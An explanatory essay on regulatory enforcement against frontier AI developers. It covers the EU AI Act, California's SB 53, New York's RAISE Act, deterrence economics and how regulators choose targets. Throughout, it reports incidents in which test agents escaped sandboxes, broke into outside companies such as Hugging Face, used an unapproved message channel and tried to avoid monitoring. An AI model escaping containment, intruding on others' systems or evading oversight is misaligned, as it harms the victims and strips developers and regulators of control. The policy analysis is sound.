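# Regulatory enforcement against large, opaque AI developers in safety and liability cases

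## The regulators, the developers and the rules

Public bodies enforce safety rules against the companies building the most capable AI models, which lawyers and legislators call frontier developers, and make them answer for harm. These regulators include the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorneys general of US states. Much of the law is new. California's statute for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026, and New York's statute starts to apply in January 2027. Most of the cases are still undecided, including those arising from a single incident in July 2026.

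### The Hugging Face incident

That July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment had no direct route to the internet, and OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards in its released products to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test answers. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the event an unprecedented cyber incident.

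Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July, after detecting an AI agent inside its infrastructure. According to OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using an unapproved message channel and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

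Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker in its technical report, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and fourteen other states repeated that figure in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI said the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data, and got into four accounts on four other services. It said its own customer data and products were unaffected. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI worked out its responsibility only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. In its first account, OpenAI had stressed that its own security team discovered the anomalous activity. The August dates are consistent with both statements, because OpenAI's own alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

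Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 30 July with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a model reached the open internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. It had managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

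### The developers

Very few companies can pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs. In autumn 2026, President Trump met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the leading American AI firms, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Nvidia mainly makes chips, while the others all build their own large models. Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI also appear on the European lists. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November, and OpenAI about $10 billion, as The Next Web reported that month. Google and Meta earn more than either, mostly from advertising.

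Most frontier AI work is concentrated in a handful of rich companies. Unlike most regulators, an AI regulator can list every company it needs to watch. But each company can outspend the regulator, and its chief executive can get a meeting with the president.

"Opaque" means that the company holds the facts that decide a case, such as what it tested, what its staff noticed and what they did next. Outsiders find out when the company publishes, when a victim notices something, or when a regulator forces an answer. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full report came five weeks after the disclosure.

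Meanwhile, OpenAI's account of the intrusion changed. On 21 July it blamed a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it described the second as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and in August it said the prototype had driven most of the intrusion. Nobody outside the company could have checked the first version, though preliminary accounts do get corrected and nothing here shows bad faith. The reported number of incidents also grew. In July OpenAI wrote of "a small number" of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials. By November, according to California's complaint, it had told the state's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts measure different things, so the growth may be smaller than it looks, and outsiders cannot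 tell by how much.

Some of the opacity would remain even if a developer disclosed everything, because the developer may not understand its own model. In July Anthropic blamed its incidents mostly on a misconfigured test set-up and said that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation after further analysis, so a regulator that had obtained every document Anthropic held on 30 July would have read the wrong one. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning leaned towards the convenient conclusion that everything was simulated, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

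### Who enforces what

No single body polices frontier developers. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces it against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities deal with other AI systems.

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission counts cyber offence and loss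 of control among the systemic risks, along with chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Article 55 is meant to cover episodes like July's.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a grace period until August 2027 for models already on the market at that date. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

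How soon it will do any of this is unclear. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with the provider about its practices, as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks fail. Staffing levels also suggest that formal action may not come soon. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them a recognised way to show compliance. Meta has not signed it, and X signed only the chapter on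 safety and security.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and implement a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers must protect employees who raise safety concerns and publish a report when they release a model. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and disclose it within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death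 or serious injury. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Private parties cannot sue over these duties, except employees who suffer retaliation.

An official analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", and the definition of a critical safety incident supports that description. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over it that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face intrusion, so it fits most naturally under deception of the developer, but no court has decided whether breaking out of a test environment counts as such deception.

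New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same two thresholds but sets a shorter reporting deadline and larger penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendment that gave it its final form on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer will then have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that would support a reasonable belief that one occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If they do not, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that a new office in the state's Department of Financial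 Services will run the scheme, and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts at the same time and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Older law that does not mention AI and has no computing threshold supplements these statutes. Every state has a consumer protection statute, enforced by its attorney general, that typically bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August relied on such statutes and on data-privacy law. They told the company to preserve its records and demanded that it stop this type of test until it could show that it had the risk under control. California went further and sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, but OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a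 problem every major laboratory has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported.

The FTC does similar work nationwide. At the end of September, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. In October, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

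Congress has passed no statute for frontier developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reported that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is under revision and that the new version would override only weaker state laws. In a voluntary accord with the White House, the companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. The White House AI task force, which includes the FTC's chairman, has since declared incident reporting a national security duty, though UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of a penalty for failing to report.

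| Rule | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Enforcer | Largest money penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Without undue delay (systemic-risk models only) | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | California Attorney General, since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
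| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | New York Attorney General and a new state office, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| State consumer protection law | Businesses generally | None | State attorneys general | Varies; California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant |
| FTC Act | Most businesses | None | FTC | Mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |

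In July 2026 the Commission could not yet fine anyone and New York's law was not in force, so California's was the only frontier statute in the table with working sanctions. The laws also differ over models that a company never releases, such as OpenAI's prototype. On paper, the state laws cover these models more fully than the European rules do, though the states' fines are smaller. The main European duties apply to models on the market, although a provider must notify the Commission while it is still developing one of the most advanced models. California and New York cover a developer from the start of training and require summaries of the risks from internal use.

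### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

A legislature can tell a company in advance what precautions to take, or it can make the company pay if someone gets hurt. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

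Events in the summer of 2026 weaken one argument for relying on liability rather than regulation. The argument is that a company that understands its risks and the cost of precautions better than any official should choose its own precautions and pay for its mistakes, because an ill-informed regulator will demand too much in one place and too little in another. On its face this applies to frontier AI, where only the developer sees the training runs and test logs. But OpenAI, which knew more than any regulator, learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced it. Anthropic searched its own records only because OpenAI had published, so the information that mattered came from a competitor. A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer could pass on such warnings routinely, whereas the prospect of a lawsuit gives each developer a reason to keep quiet.

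Ability to pay matters because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. A developer with $50 billion in assets whose model might do $500 billion of damage can lose only $50 billion, so it will take only the precautions that suit a $50 billion accident. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The problem hardly arises for an intrusion of July's size, but it does for the disasters the new statutes address. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and has no upper limit. A rule about precautions avoids much of the difficulty, because the regulator can punish a breach before a disaster happens, with a fine the company can pay.

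The case for regulation looks strongest where developers might escape being sued. A company has little to fear from liability if its victims do not notice the harm, cannot tell who caused it, or each lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did notice, but the public learned whose models were responsible only when OpenAI came forward. Victims may also prefer cooperating with the developer to suing it. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models to help it defend itself.

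Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts cost money only when something has gone wrong, while inspectors are paid every year. The advantage is smaller for AI. With so few developers to supervise, a regulator can be much smaller than those for banking or medicines, and investigating what an AI model did is a large job. When Anthropic widened its search for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass. A court would need similar work done by people the defendant had not chosen.

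Shavell thought that most serious risks call for both regulation and liability, and frontier AI fits that view fairly well. There are reasons to set rules in advance, since victims may be unable to see the harm and some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. But developers know more than officials do, which is a reason for officials not to write those rules in detail. California and New York compromise by making each large developer write and publish its own safety framework. This uses the developer's knowledge, but a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. Lawsuits by attorneys general fill part of the gap. Like private liability suits, they come after the event, but they do not depend on a victim who is willing to sue.

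### When a penalty deters

Whichever system applies, a developer that weighs costs and benefits will break a rule when breaking it pays. Let $g$ be what the developer gains from the breach, $p$ the chance that a regulator catches and sanctions it, and $S$ the size of the sanction. The expected penalty is $p \times S$, and the developer is deterred when

$$p \times S > g.$$

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by skipping a month of containment checks to finish a model sooner, and the chance of a sanction is one in ten. A $1 million penalty then has an expected cost of only $100,000, so the developer skips the checks. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to change that decision. If the regulator caught and sanctioned half of such breaches, a penalty above $40 million would be enough.

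The figures are invented, but the gain from speed is real. OpenAI said its stricter controls after the incident came "at the cost of research velocity". Opacity lowers $p$, since a regulator cannot punish what it never hears about. The statutory caps limit $S$, and $1 million is very little to a company that takes in $10 billion a quarter.

The rule also assumes that somebody at the company decides to commit the breach. According to OpenAI's account of May and July 2026, one team had seen the warning signs, but the people running the security response had not understood them. If that is right, nobody weighed a penalty against a gain at the time. A penalty could instead have influenced the company's earlier decision about how much to spend on monitoring its own models.

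## Choosing which developer to investigate

The chance of a sanction, $p$, depends partly on which developers the regulator investigates. An agency with a few dozen investigators cannot examine every developer in depth each year, so a full investigation of one leaves less time for the others. Some of the standard advice on enforcement works badly here, because economists who write about it usually have thousands of factories or taxpayers in mind, while an AI regulator has about five companies to choose from.

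### Few companies, all of them large

A short list makes comparison easier. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer considered how to regulate local monopolies, such as utilities, that know their own costs better than any official does. If the regulator sets a utility's price from the costs that the utility reports, the utility has little reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed ignoring those costs and setting the price at the average cost of the other, similar companies. With $N$ companies, where $c_j$ is the cost of company $j$, company $i$ may charge

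$$P_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j.$$

A company then keeps what it saves by cutting its costs, and the regulator can set a demanding price without knowing what the work should cost.

A regulator could use the same method to measure how careful developers are. Suppose it asks five developers how long they take to notice an agent that has left its test environment. In this hypothetical example, four answer 2, 3, 3 and 4 hours, and the fifth answers 70. The regulator can see which developer to investigate first without knowing how fast detection could be in principle. With so few companies, though, one bad performer distorts the average. If the slowest of the first four had taken 100 hours instead of 4, the fifth would be compared with an average of 27 hours instead of 3. A regulator would do better to use the median of the four, which would still be 3.

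Shleifer's method needs companies that are comparable and do not coordinate, and neither condition is assured here. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5 percent of test runs. But Mills (2026) noted in *Scoop* that the model could not complete the task in those runs without escaping. A developer that ran less demanding tests would report a lower figure and look safer. The companies are also starting to coordinate. Six of them signed an accord at the White House in September and agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). These meetings may well raise the general level of care, but they would also let the companies agree on a level that suits them, and a regulator comparing them would then find nothing wrong.

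A second advantage of concentration is that one case can change how the whole industry behaves. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to the European Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues, without giving figures, that platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously. A similar effect is plausible in AI, where a handful of rivals study one another's incident reports closely.

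Each developer matters a great deal to the place where it operates. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for half of it. The money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who seriously damaged either company could also hurt the state's budget.

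Prosecutors have faced this problem before with banks. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the agreements in which US prosecutors let large companies avoid a criminal conviction in return for payments and promises of reform. In about two-thirds of them, prosecutors charged no individual employee. Prosecutors remembered Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its 2002 conviction, putting thousands of innocent employees out of work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

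The parallel with AI is only partial, because most AI cases are civil and a fine rarely bankrupts a rich company. Fear of collapse protects a developer mainly from the heaviest sanctions, such as an order to take its main model off the market. If a regulator's only other option is a $1 million penalty, which is too small to deter a large developer, it has no effective sanction that it is willing to use. European law allows fines between these extremes, up to 3 percent of turnover, which Christoph calculates would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

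California sued OpenAI in November despite the money at stake, which shows that economic dependence does not guarantee immunity. But this is only one case, and the state sought changed practices and the surrender of profits, not closure.

### Starting with dialogue

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known strategy for a regulator with limited resources. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, and moves up through warnings and civil penalties to criminal charges and the loss of a licence only if the company keeps resisting. When the company reforms, the regulator moves back down. Most companies comply at the persuasion stage, where enforcement is cheap, because they know the regulator can escalate. The regulator therefore needs several moderate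 sanctions as well as a severe one, since a company will not believe that it could lose its licence over a minor breach.

The AI Act follows this design closely. The AI Office's powers rise from demanding documents to evaluating a model to ordering changes or a withdrawal. According to Christoph, a company that withholds documents or access risks a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. Before evaluating a model or ordering changes, the office may open a "structured dialogue". If the company offers commitments to avoid an order, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

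So far the AI Office has used the lower levels of enforcement. A Commission official told Soares in July that it intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. On 29 August, less than a month after gaining its powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. With the other set, the office escalated as Ayres and Braithwaite described, sending requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks.

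On 6 November the office sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents they had experienced and which of those incidents had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, discussed the questions with journalists in Lisbon and said that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

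Having only five companies in the industry suits this strategy in one respect, because escalation works only if the regulator remembers how each company behaved last time and the company expects to deal with the regulator again. The AI Office will keep dealing with OpenAI, whereas an inspector responsible for thousands of factories may never return to the same one.

A company's attitude in talks is a poor guide to its risks. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. A regulator that ranked companies by helpfulness would have investigated Anthropic first. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's offer concerned a different model and may have been made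 in good faith, but it did not show how well the company contained its own experiments.

The Commission's treatment of its code of practice carries the same risk. Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that signed the code can expect more trust, while those that did not can expect more requests for information. This gives Meta, which has not signed, a reason to sign, but it also draws the AI Office's attention towards Meta and away from OpenAI, which signed and had the worst incident known so far.

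Dialogue also takes time. The AI Office's second round of questions came ten weeks after its first, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in between. If each level of the enforcement pyramid takes a few months, a developer may replace the model under investigation before the regulator imposes a sanction. Regulators therefore have reason to start higher up the pyramid when an incident is severe, and Ayres and Braithwaite's general preference for persuasion allows for this.

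Researchers and civil-society organisations wanted a faster start, and before the powers took effect they wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to examine biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a major incident.

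Touzet's advice makes sense given the staffing. If the 34 people on the office's compliance team worked on only five developers, each developer would have about seven officials. If they covered all 35 or so companies that received requests in August, each company would have about one. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Legislators also planned to add to the office's work by giving it sole charge of AI products that developers build on their own models.

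### Watching past violators more closely

A regulator can also choose which developer to investigate based on compliance records. Winston Harrington, an environmental economist, wanted to explain why American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), he modelled a regulator that inspects companies in good standing rarely and recent violators often. A violator returns to good standing when an inspector finds it complying.

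Suppose a regulator can fully investigate two of five developers each year. Proper precautions cost a developer $5 million a year, the penalty for skipping them is $10 million, and an investigation always reveals whether the developer took them. If the regulator picks at random, each developer has a two-in-five chance of being investigated and an expected penalty of $4 million for skipping the precautions. Because that is less than the precautions cost, all five developers skip them.

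Now suppose one developer is on the list of recent violators, and the regulator is certain to investigate it. It would face a $10 million penalty for skipping the precautions, so it takes them. The regulator has one investigation left for the other four, so each faces an expected penalty of $2.5 million and still skips the precautions. The regulator catches one of the four, which replaces the first developer on the list the following year. With the same staff and penalty, one developer in five now takes the precautions, when none did before.

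The list can lead a developer to take precautions that cost more than the penalty. Suppose precautions cost the listed developer $12 million and the penalty is $10 million. The developer would still take them, because spending the extra $2 million this year replaces a certain $10 million penalty next year with an expected penalty of $2.5 million. Harrington called this effect leverage. It matters most where a statute caps fines, as California's and New York's do.

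Targeting works less well when most of the industry has a record of violations. If all five developers are on the list, each again has the same two-in-five chance of being investigated. The AI industry may be close to this point. According to Mills's unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in September, ranging from attempts to avoid monitoring to escapes from sandboxes. Many came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm, so a regulator would have to rank violations by severity to get a useful list.

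The small number of developers creates another difficulty. When a regulator publicly opens a case against one of five developers, the other four can guess that the regulator's best investigators will be busy for a year. A factory owner among thousands learns much less from hearing that an inspector is visiting another factory. The regulator can reduce this problem by sending every developer the same basic questions each year and randomly selecting at least one developer to investigate.

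A record also depends on which incidents people discover. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that developers themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. A list based on known incidents will therefore favour a developer that searches its logs less thoroughly.

### Pressure from Washington

Almost every developer on the AI Office's list is American, so a European case against one of them can easily become a trade dispute. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office still sent its requests a month later, but outsiders cannot tell whether the threat has made the Commission slower to open a formal investigation.

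American states face pressure from their own federal government. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers "more than minimally burdensome" (The News International, *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning*, 2026). In January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It may argue that the laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise illegal (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*).

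When he signed the order, Trump said that either the United States or China would win the AI race, and that one hostile official could stop a company that needed approval from 50 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The order also rests on the claim that a patchwork of state rules holds back innovation, particularly at start-ups. The start-up argument is weak against the frontier statutes, because their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint about the patchwork is fairer, because a developer will soon have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours to report the same incident in New York.

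Critics mostly dispute the president's authority. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW in *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress the president has no power to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them. Senator Ed Markey called the order an illegal power grab and introduced a bill to block it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* makes the narrower point that Congress itself displaced state rules for airlines and car emissions, whereas the task force has to win in court before it can displace any state law.

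Colorado, Weiser's own state, became an early test in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's law against algorithmic discrimination and the federal government moved to join the suit on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting measures that promote diversity. A senior official added that laws forcing AI models to produce false results threaten national and economic security. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department's announcement did not mention the task force, but the intervention could well be a product of Trump's order.

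Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to suspend it, as Jenner & Block also reported. xAI gained time without a ruling in its favor. A state choosing a target has to allow for such delays and for the chance that the Justice Department will support the developer. The risk is probably lower when the state relies on a general statute, as California did with its unfair competition law, because the task force's job is to challenge laws about AI.

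States have remained active despite the pressure. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, according to The News International. The fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI in August had all voted for Trump in 2024. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the states.

Federal policy is not uniform either. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review investigations and orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the agency withdrew one order, against the writing service Rytr, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. But in September 2026, the FTC confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers.

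That confirmation came a day after the companies signed their White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

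The case for the accord is that it covers all the main American developers and that they could begin immediately, while Congress has passed nothing. But NDTV Profit noted that it contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks. A regulator choosing a target may find the accord most useful as a common checklist, because the regulator can ask all the signatories for the same audit and see which of them have one.

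### OpenAI's objection

According to CBS News, OpenAI objects that California's lawsuit singles out one company for a problem common to all the major laboratories. There is good evidence that the problem is general. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, and Virkkunen said she knew of incidents at companies other than these two.

The objection that a regulator has not also pursued a developer's competitors is a weak legal defence. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a car-parts company wanted an FTC order against it suspended until the agency had dealt with its competitors. The US Supreme Court refused, and left the choice of target to the agency unless it had clearly abused its discretion. That ruling does not govern a state claim in a California court, but the same reasoning applies, because a regulator that could not sue one company without suing them all would often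 sue none.

The objection also overlooks California's allegations, which concern the safeguards OpenAI chose and the warnings it missed. Other developers may have chosen differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe incident the company had seen. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off that arose from unusual testing of an unreleased model. If they are right, the intrusion was not simply a problem that every laboratory has.

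Regulators are also scrutinizing companies other than OpenAI. The FTC has sent subpoenas to Anthropic as well, and the AI Office put its November questions to both companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, and his office says it monitors the wider industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Four days before California sued, private groups sued five leading developers together, seeking to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported.

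The objection does, however, have some merit as a criticism of how regulators choose. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Each regulator may have had good reason to pick the best-known company with the worst known incident. But together they have devoted a large share of their limited enforcement capacity to one developer, and an equally careless rival with less publicized failures would benefit for as long as litigation occupies OpenAI and slows its research.

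Bonta could answer much of this by writing to the other four large developers with the questions he asked OpenAI and, once they reply, explaining why OpenAI's conduct was worse.

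## Compelling a developer to hand over information

A developer can decline to answer a letter from an attorney general requesting information. To be sure of a reply, a regulator needs the power to penalize silence and false answers. This power works best when the regulator already knows roughly what to ask for, which it often does not when a company never releases the model.

### What a regulator cannot see

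Regulators can learn about a released model from customer complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. They have none of these sources for a model that a company uses only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared how the EU AI Act, the California and New York statutes and a federal bill treat such models. They concluded that regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out which internal models exist, what those models can do or how staff use them.

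Internal models can also be more dangerous than the ones customers get. Developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may let an internal model change experimental code or start training runs. OpenAI's unreleased prototype ran with reduced safeguards.

Near misses are just as hard to see. If an agent reaches a forbidden website but does no damage, there is no victim to complain, and the only evidence is in the developer's logs and its staff's messages and memories. This was true of the warning signs at OpenAI in late May.

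Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with internal models. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity before demanding information about it. For an internal model, the regulator needs facts such as the model's training compute and uses to establish coverage, but it cannot demand those facts until it has done so. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from any covered developer, but it would first have to know which developers were covered.

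New York keeps a register of large developers, which must file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there and renew it every two years. California has no register, but this matters little because there are so few leading developers that regulators already know who they are. Neither state has a list of the models each developer runs internally, so regulators cannot request the test logs of a prototype they don't know exists.

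The summaries of internal risk that both states require help only a little. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries omit the underlying test data, and that each developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A developer could assess a model in January, retrain it daily through February and have a very different model by March without having to report the changes before the next summary.

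The European Commission already faces the problem of needing developers' information to establish its authority to demand that information. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission's authority depends on where the escaped agents went, and the developers hold most of the logs needed to establish this. The Commission can partly avoid the problem because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models in Europe. It can demand information to check those models' compliance and ask about the incidents at the same time.

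### The Commission's powers

European law distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on a model. The Commission has different powers over each, and published accounts sometimes confuse them.

| Power | Applies to | What it yields | Largest fine for refusing | Largest fine for false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
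| Simple request (Article 75a) | AI systems under the AI Office | Documents and explanations | None | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| Request by decision (Article 75a) | AI systems under the AI Office | The same, with a duty to reply | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
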